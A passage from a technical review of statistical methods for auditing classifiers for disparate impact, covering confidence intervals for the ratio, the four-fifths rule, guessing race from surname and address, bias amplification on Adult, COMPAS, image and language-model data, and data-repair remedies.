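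The 95% interval is then T ± 1.96 σ/√n, where σ/√n equals the ratio times the standard error of its logarithm. For the 110 applicants, the interval is 0.46 to 1.14, and both ends are somewhat lower than those of the log interval.

*Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, a review of the legal and statistical literature, recommends the direct interval out of legal caution, except in small samples (about 50 people or fewer), where it behaves erratically. Both ends of the direct interval are lower than those of the log interval. For ratios of harmful outcomes, which the review mostly deals with, a claimant needs the lower end to be above 1, so the direct interval makes a disparity harder to establish. For ratios of selection rates, such as approval rates, a claimant needs the upper end to be below 1, so the direct interval makes a disparity easier to establish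 and the log interval is the more cautious choice.

Besse and colleagues checked their formula against a bootstrap, which draws people from the sample at random, with replacement, and recalculates the ratio for each new sample. On the Adult census data, 1,000 such samples gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.385, and the formula gave 0.349 to 0.384. The agreement is reassuring, but Adult has tens of thousands of records, so it is little evidence about how the formula performs on small samples. The theorem behind the formula relies on a Gaussian (normal) approximation, since it holds only as the sample grows, although Besse and colleagues write that their interval, unlike an earlier one, does not.

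The theorem also gives a test of whether the true ratio exceeds a chosen level β. The test starts from the assumption that the ratio is β or lower and rejects it, at the 5% significance level, if

(T − β)/(σ/√n) ≥ 1.645

This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the classifier's ratio is above the threshold, and reversing the test shifts the burden to whoever claims that it is below.

Which side of 0.8 has to be established matters for the German Credit data, which label a bank's borrowers as good or bad credit risks. Besse and colleagues treat a good label as a decision to lend. They found a ratio of 0.77 by borrowers' origin, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. They conclude that the data cannot show discrimination by the 0.8 standard, because they do not establish a ratio below 0.8. The data do not establish a ratio above 0.8 either. With a standard error of about 0.05, the measured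 ratio would have to be roughly 0.72 or lower to establish that the true ratio is below 0.8, and 0.88 or higher to establish that it is above. The whole interval is below 1, so the two groups' rates do differ.

Besse and colleagues use COMPAS data on 7,214 offenders, divided into Caucasian and non-Caucasian. The disparate impact ratio is 0.76 (0.72 to 0.81) for the labels, which record whether people reoffended, and 0.71 (0.68 to 0.74) for the COMPAS score. They call the level of discrimination low in both cases, which is surprising because the whole interval for the score is below 0.8. The same method gives 0.60 (0.54 to 0.65) for the ratio of the groups' true positive rates.

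### The four-fifths rule and significance tests

The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. If the bank's true approval rate is 50% for both women and men, a sample of 50 women and 60 men will produce a ratio below 0.8, with either group lower, roughly one time in four. Greenberg's *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979) showed that the rule can often flag a disparity between groups with equal chances and can also miss real differences.

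In *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) simulated employers that select people in two stages. The minority and majority applicants had the same distribution of scores, so any violation of the rule was due to chance. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, the rule gave false alarms 10% to 35% of the time when the employer selected 30% or 10% of candidates. Also requiring the difference to be statistically significant removed many of these false alarms.

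*Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several significance tests and found that they miss many real disparities in small samples. Suppose the bank's true approval rates are 40% for women and 50% for men. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference in about 18% of samples of 50 women and 60 men. An auditor would need about 385 people in each group to detect it 80% of the time.

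In large samples the problem is the opposite one, because even a trivial difference is significant. The table shows how the two methods can disagree:

| Women selected | Men selected | Ratio | 95% interval | Four-fifths rule | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 50 | 30 of 60 | 0.76 | 0.49 to 1.17 | Fails | No |
| 3,800 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.78 | Fails | Yes |
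| 425 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 to 0.93 | Passes | Yes |
| 44,500 of 50,000 | 45,000 of 50,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 0.99 | Passes | Yes |

*Using Effect Size Measures to Reform the Determination of Adverse Impact* proposes that courts should disregard small effects even when they are statistically significant. One measure it suggests is the percentage of variance in outcomes that group membership explains. Under this measure, courts would disregard the disparity in the last row, but also many others. For example, with equal-sized groups, selection rates of 40% and 50% have a ratio of 0.80, yet group membership explains only about 1% of the variance in decisions.

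According to the fair-housing review, Morris and Lobsenz found in *Significance Tests and Confidence Intervals for the Adverse Impact Ratio* (2000) that a test on the log ratio and the ordinary test on the difference both have low power at the 5% level. They suggested a less strict level or a one-sided test, but mainly recommended reporting the ratio with a confidence interval. The review recommends the same for housing cases. This is a better solution because an interval shows both the size of the disparity and how precisely the data measure it. In the third row of the table, for example, the disparity is real, but the ratio may or may not be below four fifths.

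The choice of the 5% level affects who is harmed by mistakes. A false alarm harms the organisation under investigation, while a missed disparity harms the disadvantaged group. The review gives an example with 457 people and a ratio of rejection rates of 1.25. To conclude at the 5% level that the true ratio is above 1.20, an auditor would have to measure at least 1.38. If the true ratio were 1.25, the auditor would measure a ratio that high less than 12% of the time. A significant result also rules out only chance. Cascio and Aguinis note, citing the 1987 court decision Palmer v. Shultz, that a disparity not due to chance may come from discrimination or from something legitimate.

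### Very small groups

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum size for the difference between selection rates. If a classifier refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before its treatment is significantly worse. In a group of 34, everyone would be refused by chance about 2.8% of the time, which is above the 2.5% threshold for a two-sided test. If the classifier refuses half of all people, nine refusals in a group of ten are enough.

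Ferrara and colleagues use a normal approximation when there are at least 30 people in each of the four categories (selected and refused, inside and outside the group). Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which updates a prior distribution for the unknown rates with the data. *Evaluating the adverse impact ratio and its associated uncertainty* (2025) applies the same idea to the ratio and connects it to the civil standard of proof, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. For the bank's 110 applicants, a flat prior gives a probability of about 85% that the true approval rate is lower for women, although the difference is far from significant. This probability is easier to use than a non-significant test result, but in small samples it depends heavily on the prior. The 2025 study therefore tries some priors that favour the plaintiff and others that favour the defendant.

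### Testing for amplification

The rule against amplification compares two estimated ratios. Checking whether their intervals overlap can mislead, even when the estimates are independent. In the fair-housing review's example, the 95% intervals for two rejection rates (60% of 200 people and 48% of 257) overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between the rates excludes zero.

The data ratio and the classifier ratio are not independent, because they come from the same people. If a sample happens to contain unusually many creditworthy women, the data ratio will be too high. A good classifier will approve many of those women, so its ratio will be too high as well. The shared error cancels when one ratio is compared with the other. The quantity to estimate is therefore the difference between the log ratios:

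D = ln DI(g,X,S) − ln DI(Y,S)

A negative D means amplification. Suppose the 270 people in the lending example are past borrowers whose records the bank kept out of training, and that the classifier's decisions compare with their repayment as follows:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, classifier approves | 44 | 80 |
| Repaid, classifier refuses | 16 | 10 |
| Defaulted, classifier approves | 4 | 10 |
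| Defaulted, classifier refuses | 56 | 50 |

The data ratio is 0.83, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.04, and the classifier ratio is 0.67, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.86. The intervals overlap a great deal. D is ln(0.67/0.83) = −0.22, so the classifier ratio is 0.80 times the data ratio. The delta method gives a simple variance for D. For each group, divide the number of people whose decision differs from their label by the product of the number approved and the number who repaid, then add the results:

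20/(48 × 60) + 20/(90 × 90) = 0.0094

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.097, and the interval for the classifier ratio as a multiple of the data ratio is 0.66 to 0.97. The whole interval is below 1, so the classifier amplifies the disparity. If the auditor had wrongly treated the two ratios as independent, the interval would have been 0.57 to 1.12, which includes 1, and the result would have looked inconclusive.

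A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval without the formula:

1. Take people whom the learning algorithm did not see in training. On its own training data a classifier may have memorised the labels, which pulls its ratio towards the data ratio.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size with replacement, keeping each person's group, label and decision together.
3. Calculate both ratios in the new sample and the difference D between their logarithms.
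4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values of D.

If the whole range is below zero, the data show amplification. If it includes zero, they show neither amplification nor compliance with the rule. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing to measure how exposure to bias changes the predictions of groups of AI agents. It resamples the predictions 10,000 times, keeping each test case's predictions with and without exposure together.

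The COMPAS intervals overlap between 0.72 and 0.74, and Besse and colleagues do not test the difference. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that the difference would be significant if the errors in the two log ratios had a correlation of about 0.13 or more. A score that predicts reoffending even moderately well would probably produce a correlation that high. But the published figures are rounded to two decimals, so determining whether the difference is significant would require the individual records.

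These methods treat the classifier as fixed. Retraining the same algorithm on other data, or from another random starting point, would give a different classifier with a different ratio. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that covering the uncertainty from the training data means resampling those data and refitting the model each time, which can take a lot of computation. The variation can be large. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), a model trained from five random seeds had an average ratio by gender of 3.56, with a standard deviation of 0.73. One of the two gender groups had only 69 documents, and the study drew no conclusions from this ratio. The ratio by ethnicity was more stable, with an average of 1.48 and a standard deviation of 0.08.

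### Guessing the protected attribute

So far the auditor has known everyone's group. Often nobody has recorded it. US lenders, for instance, generally may not collect an applicant's race except for mortgages. Auditors then guess race from surname and address, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is

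P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all races r′. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that the area is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. The probability that the person is Black is then 0.4 × 0.03/(0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 67%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false, for example when relatives live near each other.

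When an auditor has to guess applicants' race, wrong guesses mix the groups and can move the measured ratio closer to 1. Suppose a bank approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If 20% of the people the auditor labels Black are white, and 5% of those labeled white are Black, the measured rates are 44% and 59%, and the ratio is 0.75. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, prove a similar result for regression, where this mixing shrinks estimated disparities even if most guesses are right.

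Errors in guessed race that are related to the decisions can exaggerate a disparity. Suppose a bank approves 60% of 1,000 white applicants and 40% of 200 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. Half of the Black applicants live in mostly Black areas, and the bank approves 30% of them and 50% of the other half. If the auditor labels only the first half Black and counts the rest as white, the measured rates are 0.30 and 0.59, and the ratio falls to 0.51. Xin and colleagues found distortions in both directions when they linked the self-reported race of North Carolina voters to local car insurance premiums. Among the earlier studies they review, two of mortgages found that guessed race exaggerated disparities, and one of loan approvals found that it understated them.

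A confidence interval does not account for the error from guessing people's race, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and others (2022) showing that guessed race alone generally gives only a range of possible values for the true disparity.

Using the probabilities directly, instead of assigning each person the most likely race, can help. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tried this on the Adult data by hiding the recorded race and estimating differences in high income from the probabilities alone. For the contrast between races that the method could identify best, the estimate was 0.034 (standard error 0.017), compared with 0.028 from the recorded data. The paper presents the exercise as a caution because an off-the-shelf guess may not meet the method's assumptions.

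If errors in guessing race are unrelated to both labels and decisions among people of the same race, they move the data's ratio and the classifier's ratio towards 1 but keep them in the same order. With the error rates above, a data ratio of 0.83 becomes 0.87 and a classifier ratio of 0.67 becomes 0.75, so the amplification is still visible, though it looks smaller. But Xin and colleagues found that the errors vary with an area's racial composition and economic conditions, which also affect who repays and who gets a loan. An auditor who relies on guessed race should therefore check the comparison on a subsample of people who have stated their race.

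## Experiments that compare classifiers with their training data

Besse and colleagues tested their rule on the Adult data, which describe 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey. They trained four kinds of classifier to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. For sex, all four had a lower disparate impact ratio than the labels did.

### The Adult income study

The study treats a high income as the favourable decision, as if a bank lent to everyone it predicted to earn more than $50,000. About 11% of the women and 30% of the men earned that much. The data ratio for sex was 0.36 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.38). The ratio for ethnic origin, which Besse and colleagues reduced to Caucasian and non-Caucasian, was 0.60 (0.57 to 0.64).

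The four models were a logistic regression, a decision tree at most five splits deep, gradient boosting (which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) and a neural network with four layers. Besse and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. This gave ten ratios for each model, each calculated on people left out of its training data.

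Every model lowered the ratio for sex, and every model except the decision tree lowered it for ethnic origin. The classifier ratios appear only as plots, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The comparison is also by eye, without a paired test. In a single part of the data, with about 4,900 people, the data ratio for sex could easily range from 0.31 to 0.41 by chance.

Besse and colleagues explain the result by the models' difficulty in recognising high incomes, especially among women. To see how such unequal error rates lower the ratio, suppose a model makes these predictions:

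| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Have a high income | 11% | 30% |
| High earners the model recognises | 50% | 60% |
| Low earners the model mistakes for high earners | 2% | 8% |
| Predicted to have a high income | 7.3% | 23.6% |

The disparate impact ratio is 0.31 in the model's predictions, compared with 0.36 in the labels. The model misses high earners of both sexes. It also mistakes some low earners for high earners, and these errors offset almost half of the misses among men but only a third among women. A strict cut-off tends to produce this pattern when favourable labels are scarce.

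### Attempts to repair the Adult classifiers

Besse and colleagues then tried several simple remedies for the disparity between women and men. They left out the neural network, which had been the least accurate model. Training on equal numbers of women and men made little difference.

Besse and colleagues also tried removing sex from the inputs, because they read European data-protection rules as recommending it, but this did not help either. Both the ratios and the accuracy barely changed. They attributed this to the other variables, which together predict a person's sex well enough to make the sex column nearly redundant.

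A common legal test for discrimination fails for the same reason. An investigator submits two applications that differ only in a protected attribute and checks whether the answers differ. French courts have accepted such evidence since 2006. Besse and colleagues did the equivalent by switching the sex on each record and rerunning the classifier, and they detected no discrimination. They also built a classifier that passes the test by design. It evaluates everyone once as a woman and once as a man, and keeps the more favourable answer. Its decisions cannot depend on the recorded sex, yet the disparate impact ratio hardly changed. Switching the sex on a woman's record leaves her occupation and working hours unchanged, so the altered record does not describe a typical man.

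Training separate models for women and men raised the disparate impact ratio in every case, with little change in accuracy. The ratio rose more for the logistic regression and the decision tree than for gradient boosting, which could already fit different patterns for different groups. But separate models mostly moved the ratio back towards the one in the training data.

Only a group-specific cut-off had a large effect. Besse and colleagues left the cut-off at 0.5 for men and lowered it for women until the ratio on the training data was about 0.8. The ratio on the test data also reached about 0.8. Overall accuracy fell only moderately, but false positives among women rose sharply.

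Those errors result largely from the target ratio of 0.8. The model in the table above predicts a high income for 23.6% of men, so it would have to predict one for 19% of women to reach that ratio. Only 11% of women have a high income, so at least 8 of every 19 positive predictions for women must be wrong. Besse and colleagues write that more than half of the predictions that should have been negative among women became positive. Read literally, this means that over 44% of women received positive predictions, far more than the 19% needed. They more likely mean that over half of the women's positive predictions were wrong.

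Meeting the rule against amplification would have required a much smaller change in predictions. For the model in the table, reaching a ratio of 0.36 requires raising the share of women who receive positive predictions from 7.3% to 8.5%. The study did not test this intermediate target, so it does not show what would be lost by removing the amplification alone.

### A second test with different results

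Two of the same researchers later reported a test on Adult whose results partly conflict with the earlier ones. In *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers Using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019) trained a logistic regression and a neural network as baselines for a new method. They reported ratios for sex of 0.47 and 0.37, compared with 0.36 in the data.

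These ratios are hard to reconcile with the error rates in the same table. The last column below combines the error rates with base rates of 11% for women and 30% for men:

| | Reported ratio | True positive rate (women, men) | False positive rate (women, men) | Ratio implied by the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.80, 0.71 | 0.05, 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Neural network | 0.37 | 0.64, 0.73 | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.32 |

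According to the implied figures, the neural network amplifies the disparity and the logistic regression does not. Risser and colleagues used a single random split of the data, with a quarter held back for testing, so they could not measure how much the ratios would vary from one split to another.

The logistic regression is an exception whichever figure is used. Its error rates imply that it predicted a high income for about 34% of men and 13% of women, in each case more than the share who actually had one. It also correctly classified high-earning women more often than high-earning men, the reverse of the pattern that Besse and colleagues describe. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on how researchers prepare the data and fit the model, even on a single data set.

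### Is Adult a good test?

Adult has become a standard benchmark, and more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it by 2021. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers have relied on it too much. Its main objection is to the $50,000 income threshold. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

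Nearly all the women and Black people in the data are labeled as having a low income, so a classifier can be right about most of them by predicting that label. A logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, but 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people. In most applications, by contrast, models are less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

Ding and colleagues traced the records to their source, the Current Population Survey, and rebuilt a slightly larger version with 49,531 people and their actual incomes. This let them set the income threshold anywhere from $6,000 to about $70,000. As the threshold moved, a gradient-boosting model's accuracy and its departure from statistical parity both changed substantially. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy much more with the threshold near $25,000 than near $50,000.

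Where the line is placed probably matters just as much for amplification. If the line were much lower, most people would have the favourable label, so a cut-off of 0.5 would be lenient and the classifier's ratio might rise above the data ratio. Ding and colleagues did not measure this, but their reconstructed data would make it easy to check.

The study by Besse and colleagues has other limits. No bank made any of the decisions, and income is at best a rough guide to whether someone will repay. The data are more than thirty years old. The models used settings close to the defaults, except for the neural network, which still did worst after some tuning. These limits matter more for estimating how often, or by how much, ordinary classifiers amplify a disparity in lending than for showing that they can amplify one.

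As a replacement, Ding and colleagues built several data sets from a larger census survey. One of them, ACSIncome, keeps the $50,000 income threshold and covers about 1.66 million people in 2018, 37% of whom earned more than that. A gradient-boosting model trained on the whole country predicted a high income for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. The experiments measure parity and true positive rates, so they do not repeat the comparison with the labels.

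A classifier's disparate impact ratio can fall below the ratio in its training data only if its error rates differ between groups. Such differences are not limited to the 1994 data. In the reconstructed Adult data, from that year, a gradient-boosting model correctly identified 58.0% of high-earning white people and 46.5% of high-earning Black people. In the 2018 data, it correctly identified 66.5% and 51.7%. The gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points even though the 2018 dataset was thirty times as large.

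The results also varied more by place than by time. A model trained on 2014 data kept almost the same gap between white and Black people through 2018, although its accuracy fell a little. When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state and tested it in another, the gap could grow or shrink. A bank's check of a classifier in one region may therefore not hold elsewhere.

Ding and colleagues distinguish census data from tasks such as image recognition. A person's age, job and education never fully determine their income, so a classifier that predicts income from them will always make errors about some people. A clear photograph usually contains enough information to identify what it shows. With enough data, errors in image recognition can therefore approach zero for every group, and any amplification should disappear as they do.

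### Amplification in image classifiers

The term "bias amplification" became common through research on images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied models that predict what is happening in a photograph and whether the person in it is a man or a woman. For each activity, they compared each gender's share of the training images with its share of the model's predictions for new images. They counted an increase in the majority gender's share as amplification.

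Women made up 67% of the people in the training images of cooking, but 84% in the model's predictions. The imbalance between the sexes grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities in a collection called imSitu, and by 3.6 points across 66 types of object in another collection, COCO. Where one sex made up at least 70% of the people in the training data, the average increases were larger, at 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects respectively. Only 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects showed any amplification.

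*Directional Bias Amplification*, by Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky, identifies several faults in this measure. One is that it ignores group sizes. COCO has about 2.5 times as many images of men as of women. Men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, so the measure associates ovens with men, although an image of a woman is more likely to contain an oven than an image of a man. The model strengthened the association between women and ovens, which the measure counted as a reduction in bias.

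Another fault is that the measure combines two kinds of error. Men made up 70% of the people in images with keyboards and 83% in the predictions. The model could have predicted keyboards too often in pictures of men, or men too often in pictures of keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it predicted men too often in pictures of keyboards. It underpredicted keyboards for men, at 0.20% of images compared with 0.32% in the labels.

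Their replacement therefore measures the two directions separately. The one that matters for a lending decision runs from the protected attribute to the outcome. With two groups and one yes-or-no outcome, it simplifies to

amplification = ½ × (gap in the predictions − gap in the labels)

where each gap is the selection rate of the group with the higher base rate minus that of the other group. A positive value means that the classifier widened the gap, and a negative value means that it narrowed it.

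On COCO, this measure gave very different results. In five training runs of a standard image model, amplification from a person's sex to the predicted object averaged 0.0009 (95% interval ±0.0017), which is indistinguishable from zero. Amplification from the object to the predicted sex averaged 0.0267 ± 0.0127. Much of the effect in COCO thus seems to come from guessing people's sex, which a bank that already has this information would have no reason to do. However, an average over 66 objects can be near zero even if some of them show amplification.

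The measured amplification also depended on the cut-off. The COCO model of Zhao and colleagues labelled 75.6% of people as men, although only 71.2% were men. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off so that the model predicted the right share of men, the average amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

### How the image measures relate to the ratio

All these measures compare predictions with labels, but they can disagree about the result. For the lending example from the start, in which the bank approves 48 of 120 women and 90 of 150 men, they agree:

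| | Labels | Decisions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.67 | The ratio falls by a fifth |
| Gap between men and women | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 on the directional measure |
| Men's share of favourable outcomes | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

The measure of Zhao and colleagues is closely related to the disparate impact ratio when the numbers of women and men are fixed. The odds that a person with the favourable outcome is a woman then equal the ratio times the number of women per man, so any fall in the ratio lowers women's share of favourable outcomes. In image research, the model often predicts the person's sex as well, so the numbers of women and men can change and a fall in the ratio need not lower women's share.

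The directional measure tracks the gap, so it may not reflect a fall in the ratio when a classifier selects few people, as an earlier example showed. A value near zero is therefore weak evidence that a classifier satisfies the ratio rule.

*DPA* (2024) proposes another variant, which trains a separate model to predict the outcome from the protected attribute, once using the labels and once using the classifier's predictions, and compares the model's performance in the two cases. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that all these measures count only the change from the training data. Like the ratio rule, they therefore don't penalize inequality already present in the labels.

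### Language models and the choice of reference data

For a language model it is often unclear which data should serve as the reference. Wang and Russakovsky had a model called FitBERT fill in blanks in sentences about people's occupations, and measured how strongly an occupation influenced its choice of pronoun. They then compared the same answers with different references:

| Reference | Amplification from occupation to pronoun |
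|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common | 0.137 ± 0.023 |
| English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data | 0.037 ± 0.031 |
| US labour statistics | −0.125 ± 0.003 |

The model slightly amplified the associations in Wikipedia, but its associations were much weaker than those in the actual workforce. Calling it biased or unbiased would be misleading without saying which comparison is meant. The model did not learn from the labour statistics.

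When a language model classifies records such as those in Adult, the examples in its prompt can take the place of training data. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested several models this way, including one trained with a technique that protects individual records. Without examples, all of them predicted income no better than chance, and the gaps between racial groups were negligible. Adding examples substantially improved accuracy, and racial gaps appeared in every model. The method of choosing examples affected the gaps more than the choice of model did.

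Part of this result is almost inevitable, because a classifier that guesses at random has a ratio near 1 and can reflect a disparity in the labels only once it predicts them better than chance. On the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, the same models gave everyone the same answer, which also leaves no gap. The racial gap that appeared on Adult therefore does not show amplification. Showing that would require comparing the gap in the answers with the gap in the examples and in the test labels.

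*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared language models with traditional machine learning, using bias-reduction methods with both. On the Adult dataset, the traditional methods were more accurate, and their parity gaps were smaller than the language models' by 48.6% for sex and 60.3% for race. Stronger language models, including a large reasoning model, did not change the overall conclusion. But these relative figures are not enough to determine whether either kind of model amplified the disparity in the training data. The labels in Adult have a gap of about 19 percentage points between men and women, so a language model would have amplified the disparity if its gap was 24 points and narrowed it if its gap was 16.

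*BRIDGE the Gap* compares predictions with labels for models that score students' written answers to five questions from the California Science Test. It takes the gap in high scores between English learners and other students in the predictions, then subtracts the same gap in human raters' scores. The result is twice the directional measure. The study reports that models trained in the usual way amplify the gap because they underrate good answers by English learners.

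Only 3.76% of the English learners' answers had a high score, and these high-scoring answers made up less than 1% of all answers. The researchers added artificial examples that combined the content of other students' good answers with the writing style of English learners. This reduced the bias against high-scoring English learners about as much as adding more real answers did, which supports the researchers' view that the scarcity of such answers was a cause of the amplification.

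At such low rates, the gap understates the problem. If a model lowered only the English learners' rate, from 3.76% to 2%, the gap would grow by less than 2 points, but the ratio would fall by almost half.

### When the effect weakens or reverses

Observational studies like these cannot easily separate the causes of amplification, because groups differ in many ways at once. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by creating artificial groups. They took standard collections of small images, such as pictures of clothes and animals, and randomly divided the classes into positive and negative. They then inverted some of the images and treated inversion as the protected attribute. By changing how often they inverted positive and negative images, they could set the disparity in the labels exactly.

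In one version, 20% of the inverted images and 80% of the others were positive, so the ratio in the data was 0.25. A network that used only inversion would classify every inverted image as negative and every other image as positive. It would be right 80% of the time, but the ratio would fall to 0, and the directional measure that Hall and colleagues used would be 0.2.

The networks did not go that far, but they consistently amplified any disparity in the labels unless inversion determined the label completely. Amplification generally grew with the disparity in the data, much as Zhao and colleagues had found for activities and objects, until the disparity was close to its maximum. When inversion determined the label completely, amplification was zero for the images of clothes. It was slightly negative for CIFAR-100, a harder collection, probably because the network sometimes failed to recognise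 whether an image was inverted.

Amplification depended strongly on how hard the label was to recognise compared with the group. Inversion is easy to see, and the networks learned it first. Early in training, they were accurate on images that fitted the general pattern but poor on the exceptions, and amplification was strongest. It declined as they learned to recognise the objects. Hall and colleagues then had the network predict inversion, with the object determining the group. This made the label easier to recognise than the group, and early in training the network narrowed the disparity.

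They confirmed this by blending a picture showing the group with a picture showing the class. The networks narrowed the disparity when the class picture was more visible and began to widen it as the group picture became dominant.

This fits what happened with Adult, where removing sex from the inputs made no difference because the other variables revealed it. It also fits *BRIDGE the Gap*, where a simple classifier, given one answer from an English learner and one from another student with the same score, could tell which was which about 80% of the time. The decision tree that did not amplify the disparity in ethnic origin may be a related case, since a tree limited to five questions can use few weak signs of a person's origin, but Besse and colleagues did not test this.

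Hall and colleagues varied the training set from a tenth of CIFAR-100 to all of it and found that amplification was highest at intermediate sizes, so more training data does not always reduce amplification. Networks trained on very few images probably memorised accidental patterns and did not learn the disparity well enough to amplify it, while those trained on many images learned to recognise the objects.

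Amplification also varied with model size and was lowest in medium-sized networks. Very small networks amplified the disparity because they relied on the easy signal, and very large ones amplified it perhaps because they could use group membership to become more confident. The strength of regularisation that minimised amplification was nearly three times the strength that maximised accuracy, so developers who tune a model only for accuracy may end up with more amplification than necessary. This is consistent with the mixed effects of regularisation that Subramonian and colleagues found.

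When a model can predict its labels almost perfectly, its predictions have about the same disparity as the labels. Risser and colleagues trained a network to tell the digits 5 to 9 from the digits 0 to 4, and rotated half of the images to create two groups. They then mislabelled 65% of the rotated sevens in the training data, which lowered the data ratio from about 1 to about 0.87. The trained network's predictions had a ratio of 0.87 on the training images and 0.86 on new ones. The network barely amplified the disparity in its training labels, but that disparity came entirely from the mislabelling. On the new images, which were labelled correctly, it identified 96% of the digits 5 to 9 in the unrotated group and 83% in the rotated group.

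## Methods for raising the ratio and what they cost

A classifier can produce unequal selection rates without using the protected attribute if other features reveal it. Feldman and colleagues based a test and a remedy on this connection. If nobody can guess an applicant's sex from the other features, a classifier that uses only those features can't approve women and men at very different rates.

### Guessing the group from the other features

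Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone can guess. If 90% of applicants are men, guessing "man" every time is right 90% of the time. The balanced error rate avoids this by averaging the error rates of the two groups:

BER = ½ × [P(guess is "woman" | man) + P(guess is "man" | woman)]

Always guessing "man" gives a balanced error rate of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

To link this to the disparate impact ratio, use a classifier's decisions as guesses. Guess that everyone it approves is a man and everyone it refuses is a woman. The errors are then the men it refuses and the women it approves. If p₀ and p₁ are the selection rates of women and men,

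BER = ½ × [(1 − p₁) + p₀] = ½ − ½ × (p₁ − p₀)

Selection rates of 0.4 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.8 and a balanced error rate of 0.45. Rates of 0.04 and 0.05 give the same ratio but a balanced error rate of 0.495, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The balanced error rate depends on the difference between the selection rates, so it is close to 0.5 when a classifier selects few people.

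At a ratio of 0.8, p₁ is 1.25 × p₀ and the balanced error rate is ½ − p₀/8, which Feldman and colleagues use as their threshold. Anyone can use a classifier with a ratio of 0.8 or less to guess a person's group with at most this error. Conversely, anyone who can guess the group that well can build a classifier with a ratio of 0.8 or less by approving everyone they take to be a man.

### Certifying and repairing the data

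The theorem leads to a test that does not require access to a company's classifier:

1. Train a model to predict the group from the other features with the lowest possible balanced error rate.
2. Estimate the disadvantaged group's selection rate p₀ from the data and calculate ½ − p₀/8.
3. If the model's error is above this threshold, certify that classifiers using these features will not have a ratio of 0.8 or less.

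The certificate depends on the model used in the first step, because a better one might still predict group membership. It also depends on the selection rate. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 1/(1 + d/p₀), where p₀ is the group's selection rate and d is 1 minus twice the lowest achievable balanced error rate. If that error is 0.45, d is 0.10. A classifier that approves 40% of women then has a ratio of at least 0.8, but for one that approves 4%, the lower limit is only 0.29. A bank that certified its data using past repayment rates and then lent to very few people would have little assurance.

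Feldman and colleagues tried the test on the Adult data, the German Credit data and the results of 118 firefighters on the New Haven promotion exam. They used the original version and 20 altered versions of each data set. The test gave false assurances only in a few cases very close to the threshold.

The altered versions came from a remedy they call repair. Repair ranks people within their own group on each feature, then gives everyone at the same rank the same value. With two groups, this can be the midpoint of the two original values. In their illustration, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The order within each group and the labels stay the same, but any cut-off on the repaired score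 selects the same share of women as of men.

Repair can also be partial, which gives up some parity to keep more accuracy. Feldman and colleagues measured how much repair reduced balanced accuracy (1 minus the balanced error rate) in predicting the label. With a support vector machine, full repair for sex lowered it from about 74% to 72% on Adult. On German Credit, where they compared borrowers on either side of age 25, it fell from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired features were useless for prediction. They suspect that the difference lies in the data sets themselves. Repairing Adult for both sex and race lowered balanced accuracy about as much as repairing it for whichever of the two caused the larger drop alone.

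### Moving whole records with optimal transport

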